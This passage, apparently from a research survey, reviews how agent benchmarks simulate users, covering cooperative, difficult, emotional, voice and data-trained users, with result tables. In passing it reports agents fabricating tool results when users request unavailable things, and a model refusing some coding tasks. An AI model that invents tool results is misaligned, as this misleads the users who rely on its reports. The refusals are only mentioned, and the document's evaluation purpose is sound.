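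This reasoning is convincing for facts about the phone, but less so for the claim that tools greatly reduce the need for written instructions. The telecom user still works from a page of guidelines, several of which exist because of the tools. The user has to ask for one action at a time, base its answers on real tool results, and ask for clarification if it doesn't know which tool to use. Barres and colleagues did find fewer errors by simulated users in telecom than in retail and airline, and all the telecom errors consisted of ending the conversation too early, which having a phone to operate doesn't prevent. But the comparison is between different domains, and a person who wants a working phone is simpler to play than one with a list of conditions about flights and payment. Giving tools to the retail and airline customers would be a fairer test, which Barres and colleagues haven't yet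 tried.

The tools also make the simulated user more competent than many people who call for help. The mock phone has no menus to search through, although Sierra writes that an agent can't just say "Turn on data roaming" but has to make sure the user knows how to find the setting. When the agent asks the librarian to reset her APN settings, which connect the phone to the company's data network, she may not know the term and may express anxiety, but she then carries out the step perfectly by calling a function named reset_apn_settings.

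Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice. A good support technician works out what the customer believes about the phone and adapts the explanation. But an agent can do well on these tasks by naming the right steps in the right order, as long as the simulated user can match the words to a tool.

### Scores in 2026

The telecom tasks went from very hard to nearly solved in less than a year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a score of 98.0% without prompt tuning and with GPT-4.1 still playing the user. *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 in first place with 99.1%, equivalent to 113 of the 114 tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash next with 98.8%.

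Scores this close to the ceiling can't distinguish good agents from better ones. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its overall index with τ³-bench's banking tasks, which it considered harder and better at separating the leading models. It has since replaced the banking tasks too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, a database of recorded trials, marks the benchmark as saturated.

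The new scores also limit what we can conclude from the ablation. An agent that succeeds in 98% of tasks with a user can gain at most two points by working alone. The drops of 18 and 25 points therefore apply to models from early 2025, although the paper's lay summary for ICML 2026 still says that "the best current assistants" succeed on only 34–49% of the tasks. A 98% score also means that the simulated user causes at most 2% of runs to fail.

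What the agents have learned is less clear. They may have become much better at diagnosing problems and giving instructions. They may also have practiced on similar tasks, since a generator that produces thousands of automatically graded problems is as useful for training as for testing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) trains agents this way in a dual-control environment, using the result from the benchmark's checking program as the reward. Either way, the agents earned their scores with a cooperative user who never presses the wrong button or falsely claims to have restarted the phone.

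### Other benchmarks with users who act

The idea has influenced how researchers think about simulated users. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a proposal for testing service agents, cites τ²-Bench to show that the user can take an active part in the environment. But newer benchmarks don't always adopt the idea. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 domains, including hotels, cruises and kayak rental, but all 76 tools belong to the assistant and the simulated customer only talks. This is sensible for bookings, which a customer can leave entirely to the assistant. The benchmark is broader than τ²-Bench, but it doesn't test whether an agent can guide someone.

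*VISTA* lets the user do more than τ²-Bench does. Its simulated user can call tools and can also click, type and scroll on the web page where the agent's chat window appears. At each step the user reads the page, and a language model decides whether to call a tool or act on the page. This user can get stuck in an interface. In one example from the paper, the user types into the chat that it can't see the button for rescheduling an exam. This kind of problem can't occur with John Smith's phone.

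The toolkit's developers tried it on a shopping assistant and on the support agent of an education platform, with simulated users who acted only through tools, only through the page, or through both. Tools are cheap and reliable but restrict the user to actions that a developer has prepared. A user who works only through the page can do anything it allows, but the model simulating the user has to read long, messy page code, which costs more and leads to more mistakes. When a conversation fails, an evaluator then has to work out whether the agent was at fault or the user clicked the wrong thing.

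For the education platform, the developers made eight mock tools for user actions such as logging in, editing an account or canceling a test. The tools return realistic responses, including errors when, for example, a student tries to reschedule less than an hour before the exam. They don't change the platform's real database, so it is safe to test an agent that is already in service. But when the user "cancels" a test, the agent may look up the booking and find it unchanged. In τ²-Bench, by contrast, changes on the phone and in the company's records affect the same simulated service, so the grader can check whether the agent and the user together got it working.

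## Writing difficult behaviour into the simulated user

Some researchers think simulated customers like John Smith and Mei Davis make a test too easy. John follows every instruction about his phone, and his brief allows him only mild frustration. Mei is feeling low, but she answers the agent's questions. Real customers ask for things a shop doesn't offer, wander off the subject, lose their temper and press "send" halfway through a word. A developer who tests only with cooperative customers won't see how the agent handles difficult ones until after release.

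Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, call the existing simulated users "agent-friendly". They instead choose the difficulties an agent should be able to handle and write each one into the simulated user. A designer can then run the same task with and without one kind of behaviour and attribute the difference in success to that behaviour. The personas in τ²-Bench don't allow this comparison, because each task has only one persona.

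### Keeping the goal intact

The simplest method is to add a line such as "you are impatient" to the brief, but the model may then play impatience so thoroughly that it omits a fact the agent needs. Shim and colleagues therefore start with a cooperative customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini, and add software that protects the customer's goal. The software splits the brief into pieces, such as a user ID, a route and a new travel date, and ticks off each one when the customer states it. If the customer tries to leave with pieces unstated, the software adds them to the message. Another check stops the customer from leaving too soon, for example after saying "go ahead" but before the agent has made the booking.

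The researchers took four kinds of difficult behavior from marketing studies and from logs of people talking to chatbots:

- For unavailable requests, a model invents three extra wishes that the agent's tools can't satisfy, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The brief includes them only on condition that the agent can fulfill them, so the correct outcome stays the same.
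- For digressions, a model writes a remark or question in the voice of a randomly chosen character and merges it with the customer's message. If the agent ignores it, the customer complains.
- Impatience starts when the agent reports a failure, or hasn't finished although it has all the facts. Each such event makes an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry more likely. After the first outburst the customer stays cynical.
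- Incomplete messages are either fragments like "Book train, 2" or sentences cut off partway, like "I want to res". The software counts whatever was lost as unsent, so the customer has to supply it later.

### What difficult users cost

The team tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. Each task ran four times. These are the success rates on τ-bench:

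| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

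Each figure comes from 628 conversations, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Digressions had a clearer effect. Averaged over the five agents and both benchmarks, they lowered the success rate by 29% relative to cooperative users. Incomplete messages lowered it by about 18%, unavailable requests by 12% and impatience by 11%.

The transcripts give some idea why. When a user wanted something unavailable, Qwen3-235B made up tool results 1.13 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 times for cooperative users. When users were impatient, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's τ-bench messages that contained an apology rose from 2% to 12%. Agents have only 30 steps per conversation, and apologies and small talk use them up. When Shim and colleagues allowed 50 steps on MultiWOZ, digressions lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 13 points instead of 21, so the limit caused a good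 part of the drop but not all of it.

All five agents are weak by current standards, so a training experiment from the same paper may now be more relevant than their scores. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative users succeeded with 91.6% of such users on MultiWOZ, but with only 61.2% of those who asked for something unavailable. After training on the same number of conversations, with difficult users mixed in, it reached 93.5% and 85.7%. For a developer, this is probably the best argument for simulating difficult users, because the test revealed a weakness that training could reduce.

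### The same difficulties in fixed messages

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed user messages instead of a simulated user who reacts to the agent. This gives tighter control because every agent receives the same words. The benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in 59 small simulated services. For each task, a language model writes an ideal set of user messages and then rewrites it in six difficult ways, which makes 1,638 test cases including the ideal versions. The last column shows the average success rate of five leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

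| Version | What the rewriting does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nothing | 42.9% |
| Goal switching | Adds interruptions and side goals | 39.3% |
| Impatience and hostility | Adds blame, pressure or rudeness | 38.1% |
| Information overload | Buries the request in irrelevant detail | 35.9% |
| Contradictory constraints | Adds conditions that conflict | 33.7% |
| Fabricated parameters | Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
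| Underspecification | Drops times, places or names | 23.5% |

Rudeness reduces agents' performance relatively little here too. Irrelevant material also does less harm than in the experiments with digressions, possibly because the user is fixed. An agent can ignore an aside in RUT-Bench without consequence, whereas the reactive customer in those experiments complains when ignored, which makes the conversation longer.

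Success is low even with ideal messages because the grader is strict. The agent has to make every essential tool call, in a permitted order, and leave the right final state. The most common failure was making calls in the wrong order, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfident agents changing a record before looking it up. The benchmark's design may also contribute. According to the instructions for its error analysis, some tools whose names begin with "get" or "search" count internally as tools that change data, so an agent can break the order by doing what looks like a lookup.

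RUT-Bench also has two measures of user experience, both scored from 0 to 1 by a language model that reads the conversation. Informational honesty is high if the agent sticks to what it knows from the conversation and its tools, without inventing facts or capabilities. Tool discipline is high if it avoids blind decisions and unauthorized actions. Leading models did well on both but completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. The measures help distinguish careful failures from reckless ones, but the name "user experience" overstates what they cover, because neither measures how much effort the conversation took or whether the user would have been satisfied.

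### Users with feelings, who can walk out

*τ-Emotion-Bench*, from October 2026, keeps simulated users reactive and gives each one an emotion. A program first builds a sequence of tools that can follow one another, and language models turn it into a request from a particular customer. Another model then predicts how that customer would feel. Software matches the prediction to one of 594 conditions, which combine 22 emotions with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust. For example, Ava Lopez wants to pay for an order with her Mastercard because her gift card is nearly empty. Her brief describes her as jumpy and in need of quick reassurance.

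These users can also walk out, ending the conversation as unsatisfied, if the agent asks too many redundant questions or answers coldly when they need comfort. The agent then gets a reward of −1 unless it had already succeeded. The penalty for needless questions therefore varies with the customer. Users walked out of 526 of the 7,048 conversations that the researchers generated for training. The rate varied by domain, from 1 of 243 conversations with a restaurant to 95 of 325 with a school.

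With Qwen3-235B simulating the users, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate of the agents, at 55.9% of attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 32.2% of tasks. When GLM-5.2 simulated the users instead, DeepSeek's success rate rose to 77.5%, and GLM-5.3's rose from 51.9% to 78.6%. The same four agents led with both user models, so the choice of user model affected the ranking less than the scores.

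It is unclear how many of the failures come from the users' emotions. Each task has a neutral version for comparison, but the main results include no scores for it. In the error analysis, the most frequent faults were misread requests, calls in the wrong order, wrong arguments and missed actions, while neglect of the user's feelings made up less than 1.7% of faults in every domain. An upset customer might well cause an agent to misread a request, but the tasks are also long, and long tasks are hard with calm customers too. The average reference solution has 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. Running the neutral versions would separate the effect of emotion from that of length. Until someone does, the benchmark is better evidence that agents are unreliable on these tasks than that emotions cause the unreliability.

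### A willing caller on a bad line

In spoken conversation, even a cooperative customer can be hard to serve because the agent can't hear her properly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes voice tests, now part of τ³-bench, that turn the customers in 278 τ²-Bench tasks into callers. The tasks and the database check are the same as in the text version, so text and voice scores are directly comparable.

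The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, which lets them talk over each other. The commercial voice services keep time by the audio they receive, so the simulation can pause while GPT-4.1 decides what the caller should do. Speech software reads the caller's words in one of several voices. The program then mixes in traffic, chatter or a barking dog, compresses the sound as a phone line would, and drops about 2% of the audio frames. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". Callers also cough and say "hold on" to somebody else in the room. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, and there is no noise or interruption.

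GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51% in clean conditions and 26%, 35% and 38% in realistic ones. Most of the gap therefore exists even in clean conditions, without any added difficulty. Speech may not be its main cause, because GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed only 54%.

On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time.

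| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Realistic (everything) | 30% | 45% | 39% |

There are only 114 retail tasks, so the apparent benefit of interruptions to xAI's agent is probably noise. The agent's 18-point drop with accents is too large to dismiss, and would matter to any company whose callers don't all sound American. An average over all three agents would have hidden it. The researchers call this finding indicative rather than definitive because the accents are synthetic. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only recordings of real people, with the hesitations and false starts of natural speech. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-Realtime, completed 60% of the tasks on a single attempt,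 but the figures aren't comparable because the tasks are different.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's blog post *τ-voice* reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The last 29 points came from xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast, which reasons before it speaks. This supports the suspicion that missing reasoning caused much of the original gap. However, Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for the same model, according to the news article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. In the same tests, GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), scored 39.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 37.7%. The 15-point difference between the two results for the xAI model is a reason not to compare voice scores from different testers.

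### How often, and how strongly

A designer who prescribes difficult behavior also decides how common it is. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and it found difficult behavior in 22.6% of them. In RUT-Bench the share is six in seven. GPT-5.4's overall score on the benchmark is 37.3%. If difficult users were as frequent as in WildChat, and the six kinds equally common, it would be about 42%, only two points below its score with ideal users. The overall score therefore describes a clientele that probably no company has. The separate score for each behavior doesn't have this problem, and a company that knows its own customers can weight them accordingly. (WildChat is itself an imperfect guide, since people chatting with a general assistant may behave differently from people who want a refund.)

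Combinations of difficult behaviours are especially easy to overdo. When Shim and colleagues gave simulated users two at once, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench fell from 45.5% to as low as 33.8%. The two lowest scores came from combining digressions with impatience and digressions with incomplete messages. The researchers consider these pairs less natural, because a customer in a hurry seldom digresses, and because people send fragments when they type to a service but digress more in online posts or face to face.

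Intensity is harder to control than frequency because it depends on how a model responds to an instruction. *τ-Emotion-Bench* instructs its simulated users to show their emotion "aggressively" in every message. One of them, an excited patient booking a cardiology appointment, asks the agent to confirm a $50 copay and adds "You're absolutely crushing it!" Some patients may talk like this, but a test full of them mostly measures how agents handle unrealistically exaggerated emotion.

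Models can also underplay difficult behaviour. When Shim and colleagues only described the behaviours in the prompt, without the extra software, a user who was both impatient and terse lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ by about one point. With the software, the drop was more than 12 points. Human annotators found the user simulated with the software more realistic in roughly 70% of comparisons. That is some support for the software, but the annotators had no real customer to compare the simulations with. The user simulated with the software could still be less realistic than the prompt-only one in how much trouble it causes.

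### Difficult or impossible

No agent can pass if the simulated user never reveals a necessary fact, leaves before the agent can finish, or makes two incompatible demands. Failure in these cases is unrelated to the agent's ability. All four benchmarks have some protection against this.

Shim and colleagues check after every conversation whether the user has stated each piece of the goal, and rerun the conversation if not. Of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed the check, and in about half of those the checking model was wrong, for instance because it didn't treat "Wi-Fi" as "internet". So the agents nearly always had the information they needed. However, a sensible response wasn't always available to them, because the researchers removed the option of transferring the customer to a human. In an earlier trial, GPT-4.1-mini had used that option in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and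 in 87 with impatient ones. Removing it prevents agents from avoiding the test by transferring the customer, but many companies would want a furious customer to reach a person.

The protection is weakest in RUT-Bench. Its designers ran every reference solution to confirm that it works, and a language model checked that the agent could infer each necessary detail from the conversation. But the instructions for underspecified messages allow the rewriter to drop details that the agent can recover only by asking, and the user's messages are fixed, so a question may never get an answer. Contradictory messages must contain two conditions that can't both hold, but the expected result is still that of the original task, so an agent that sensibly stops to ask which condition matters more fails. Yang and colleagues interpret such stops as excessive caution. Some probably are, but the large drop for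 underspecified requests surely includes cases in which asking was right.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* has the most thorough checks. Software replayed the reference solutions, and people reviewed all 580 tasks and corrected the reference answers of 101. For all but 15 tasks, at least one of 18 models succeeded. On selected tasks that the tested models had failed every time, a person took the agent's place and succeeded with the same tools and the same emotional user. Unlike the replays, the runs by the models and the person included the difficult user. These runs confirm that an agent can reach the correct final database, but reaching it doesn't guarantee good service. In one printed trial, the person playing the agent assures the user, Ava Lopez, that a camera is rugged enough for outdoor use, although the product data lists only its resolution, color and whether it is waterproof.

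Success on the text version of a voice task shows that the underlying problem can be solved. Two raters examined 91 failed voice calls, drawn from tasks that agents had mostly passed in text or in clean audio. They blamed the agent for the first critical error in 77 calls and the simulated caller in 14. Many of the agents' errors were misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. These results don't show whether a person would have heard them correctly. Testing a human clerk on the same noisy line would answer that, and would also give the voice agents a fairer target than GPT-5 reading clean text.

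## Building the user from records of real conversations

A designer who writes impatience or vagueness into a simulated user's brief has to guess how people express it and how often. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants have records of real conversations that could replace much of this guesswork, and several research groups now build simulated users from such records. Some groups train a language model to write the next user message, while others use the records to decide how an ordinary model should behave.

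### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor user

The models that usually play customers, such as GPT-4.1, were trained to be helpful assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this training makes them worse at imitating users. A good assistant writes complete, well-organized answers without spelling mistakes and goes along with what the other party wants, whereas people type as little as they can, reveal what they want bit by bit, and insist on getting it.

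Their alternative is UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. They started with 343,951 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what the user wanted in each. A conversation with K turns becomes K + 1 training examples. In the first, the model sees only the summary and writes the user's opening message. In the rest, it also sees the conversation so far and writes the next user message or, in the last example, a marker that ends the conversation. The summaries make it possible to steer the model toward a task, but they deliberately leave out details so that the model doesn't just repeat what it has read.

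UserLM-8b grew out of a base model, Llama 3 8B, which had learned to continue text but not to be an assistant. Starting from the assistant version of Llama gave worse results. To measure how well a model predicts what people type, Naous and colleagues used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to each token the person actually wrote. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b reached 7.4 and the assistant version of Llama 3 8B reached 36.3.

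Six further tests compared its behavior with that of ordinary models playing users. In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model that then picks an answer is acting as the assistant again. In the goal test, the assistant can't say who sang a certain song and suggests reading about unusual instruments instead. The simulated user should stick to the question. All figures are out of 100.

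| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the goal summary (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation where the person did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
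| Keeping to the goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

A stronger assistant is not reliably a better simulated user. Naous and colleagues report that GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three tests and lost on the other three. These results are too mixed to support their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users.

The choice of user also changed the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but the experiment had no human users for comparison. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and some of the failures may come from the missing information. UserLM-8b also added demands of its own far more often (43.8% against 1.1%), such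 as a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, so the lower score may be realistic.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) come closer to customer service in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*. At the telecommunications company Orange, they trained models of at most about a billion parameters on 87,677 support chats between customers and staff. Sixteen volunteers then compared whole conversations without knowing which were real. They judged conversations from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model almost as realistic as the real ones, with a rating of 1103 against 1111, and ranked gpt-4o-mini last with 845. A classifier could still separate the Qwen conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy, so the simulated customers differed from real ones in ways that readers of single conversations didn't notice. Each model also wrote the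 support agent's side, so the ratings don't apply to the customer alone.

### Imitating a person's words or their state of mind

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating messages teaches a model the wrong thing. If someone tends to express disagreement with "bad idea" and a row of emojis, a model can pick up the emojis and still get the person's opinion wrong. Their system, HumanLM, learns to generate a hidden state before it writes the reply. The state has six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. For a comment on a news report about wildfires, it might consist of sympathy for the victims, irritation at a slow rescue and a taste for sarcasm.

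During training, HumanLM proposes states for the person, and a language model that has read the person's actual reply rates how well each state fits. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated states and replies more likely. Rating only the replies would give a less clear signal, because a reply with the right emotion and the wrong stance can get the same rating as one with the wrong emotion and the right stance. After training, HumanLM writes out its reasoning about the person's state before composing the reply.

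On a benchmark of 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, HumanLM's replies scored only 13.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, averaged over six sources such as news comments and book reviews. This was a relative gain of 16.3% over the best alternative. The gain was smallest on conversations with AI assistants, the source most relevant here, where HumanLM scored 6.1, the next best method 5.8 and UserLM-8b 2.5. UserLM-8b is at a disadvantage on this test because it was trained to write like users in general, not to reproduce one person's reply. In a separate study, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against about 33% expected by chance.

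These tests examine one reply at a time, so they don't show that HumanLM can keep a hidden state consistent through a long conversation. A hidden state still seems well suited to modeling a customer, whose mood and aims should carry over from one message to the next.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce simulate users without training a model. They had GPT-4o read the messages of 7,311 WildChat users and write instructions for imitating each one, which produced 7,275 usable profiles. A profile has up to 15 commands, each with quotations from the person's messages. For example, one command, to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, comes with the quotation "hmm i think the older people". The quotations show how strongly to follow each command, since a command alone can lead to caricature.

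To test the profiles, they took 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o pursue the same goal as the original user, with and without the profile. They first removed any quotations from that conversation from the profile. Another GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five dimensions. The match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Much of the starting figure comes from technical knowledge, which matched in 93% of cases even without a profile. On the other four dimensions (temperament, language, pacing and how the user shares information), the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. It's unclear how high the rate could go, since a person may write differently from one conversation to the next.

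Zhu, Tan and colleagues also replaced τ-bench's instructions about the customers' mood and manner with randomly chosen profiles. GPT-4.1 was the agent, and the figures are averages over six models playing the customer.

| Customer | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench's original brief | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Task facts only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Task facts and a real person's profile | 45.1% | 64.9% |

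The retail tasks were harder when the simulated customer had a handwritten mood than when it had a real person's style. The handwritten moods also affected some of the models playing the customer more than others. When the brief described a customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions like "choking back tears", while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now."

The researchers call the profiles a realistic stress test, but their own examples cast doubt on that. In one, the brief named two reservations to cancel, but the customer, who had a terse profile, wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent canceled four. In another, a customer who was supposed to insist on a refund and never cancel agreed to a cancellation at the first offer, because the profile came from a hesitant person. Part of the drop probably comes from customers who stopped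 following their brief. People who write tersely about their homework may well be specific when their own flights are at stake. The effect also depended heavily on the model playing the customer, ranging from a gain of 5.7 points on retail tasks to a loss of 15.5.

### What people do while an agent works

WildChat mostly shows people talking to a chatbot. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,000 sessions with agents that use tools, half from an internally deployed assistant and half from two public collections. The user wrote more than once in 75.9% of the sessions. These sessions had a median of 10 user messages and an average of 99 tool calls.

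Users corrected the agent in 38.7% of the longer sessions, and 36.0% of the corrections came right after a step in which the agent used a tool. The most common complaint, with about 7,000 cases, was that the agent had lost track of something said earlier. The next most common were objections to its approach (2,100) and to the format of its output (1,900).

These counts are rough. The software searched for words such as "wrong", "fix" and "redo", so it would count a programmer's request to fix a new bug as a correction. The researchers also report corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, although by their definition only a later message can be a correction. Even so, the pattern is a problem for scripted users and for customers like Mei Davis, who can't see the agent's work.

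PersonaForge, a simulated user, starts from a real person's opening request. A language model uses the request to invent a plausible author, with an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill, areas of knowledge and facts to reveal later. Fixed rules keep the user's messages short, limit each to one question and make the user check numbers and code.

In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) took a narrower set of facts from their records and measured them more carefully. They used 20,859 sessions with a coding assistant deployed inside a company, of which 13,530 changed code, and classified how users described their problems. A user can report the symptom clearly or vaguely, and can offer no theory of the cause, a correct theory, a tentative wrong one or a firm wrong one, which gives eight ways of describing a problem. For example, if a program exports dates one day early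 because it converts the time zone twice, a user who is clear and has a correct theory reports the early dates and suspects the double conversion. A vague user with a firm wrong theory writes that the export "looks off", rules out the time zone and blames the template.

According to Wu, Luo and colleagues, most benchmarks assume a user who is clear and correct, but only 19.03% of the 13,530 sessions open with one. Users stay clear and correct for five turns in a row in only 0.72% of all sessions, and in 2.81% of those long enough to allow it. Another 52.98% of sessions open with a clear symptom but no theory of the cause. About 72% of users therefore start by describing the problem clearly, and most of them lack a correct diagnosis, so users are closer to the ideal than the 19% figure suggests.

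In the benchmark, each task has a fixed pool of things the user can say: clear and vague descriptions of the symptom, a correct idea about the cause, and a wrong one. Software draws the sequence of the user's manners in advance, using the frequencies in the records, so it is the same for every agent. After each of the agent's turns, the benchmark runs the project's tests. The designers' rules then determine what the user talks about. If the agent has asked a question, the user answers it. Otherwise, the user raises the most serious failure that a user could notice, in the manner set for that turn.

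An agent that fixes everything within the limit of K turns scores

(K + 1 − k) / K,

where k is the number of turns it used, and an agent that doesn't scores zero. K is 5 for tasks with one bug and 8 for tasks with two. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half. An agent that fixes a single bug at once scores 1, one that asks a question first scores 0.9, and one that needs a second attempt scores 0.8, so a useful question is cheaper than a failed repair.

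Eleven agents attempted 72 tasks. These are the top four by this score, and the lowest.

| Agent | Solved in 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 8 turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

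GPT-6-Astra's lead after eight turns is a single task. The difference on the first turn is more substantial, with 23 tasks solved by Claude Fable 5.1 and nine by GPT-6-Astra, and a benchmark with single requests would show only that. (Fable refused some tasks, which count as failures.)

Wu, Luo and colleagues then ran four agents on the 50 single-bug tasks with a user who was always clear and correct. Three scored higher than with the varied user: Claude Opus 5 (0.688 against 0.668), GPT-6-Astra (0.656 against 0.580) and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash (0.628 against 0.562). Kimi-K3 scored lower (0.428 against 0.470). With 50 tasks, failing one that it would otherwise have solved at once lowers an agent's score by 0.02. Opus's difference equals one such task and Kimi's about two, so either could be due to chance. GPT-6-Astra's equals nearly four. The four agents ranked in the same order with both users,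 which suggests that an ideal user inflates scores more than it distorts this ranking.

A single model, either GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5, judged each turn and wrote the user's next message. A model from the other family then reviewed the result and rewrote 40.9% of the decisions. That figure is a reason for concern about benchmarks that use one model for both jobs without review.

### Judging a simulated user by the assistant it trains

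Developers also use simulated users to train assistants through reinforcement learning, rewarding an assistant when it does well with them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a simulated user by how well the assistant trained with it then serves people.

They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and varied only the simulated user each copy trained with. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on the user messages in WildChat, much like UserLM-8b. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each of at least five turns.

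People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

Testing each assistant with both simulated users helps to explain this. With the role-playing user, both trained assistants scored about 88 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the learned user, the assistant trained on role-play fell to 72.9, while the one trained with the learned user scored 82.5. The assistant trained on role-play did worse because it had adapted to a tidy, cooperative user.

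Better role-playing narrows the gap with the learned user. When Suh and colleagues gave the role-playing user personas, the resulting assistant beat the original in 61.3% of comparisons on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real requests, up from 55.4% with the plain version. With the learned user, the figure was 68.4%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger learned user raised the figure to 75.0%. WildBench may favor the learned user, because its requests also come from WildChat users. The study with people doesn't have that weakness, but it included only the plainest role-playing user, so nobody has yet shown that people would notice the learned user's advantage over a good role-playing one.

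It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agents with tools. The learned user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Suh and colleagues leave settings like τ-bench to future work.

Lv and colleagues trained tool-using agents on 6,300 PersonaForge conversations. On their own benchmark of 138 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 76.2% to 80.3% and MiMo-V2-Flash from 60.4% to 76.1%. Training the Qwen model on the same amount of replayed real conversations left it at 75.6%, slightly below where it started. Lv and colleagues explain that a replayed user can't adapt to what the agent does, which fits what TurnFlow found about recorded messages. Suh and colleagues' learned user also came from real data, but it could react. PersonaForge's gains may come partly from testing with the same kind of user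 as in training. On tasks from another benchmark, the gains were smaller, at 1.4 points for Qwen and 10.1 for MiMo.

### Whose conversations, and with which assistant

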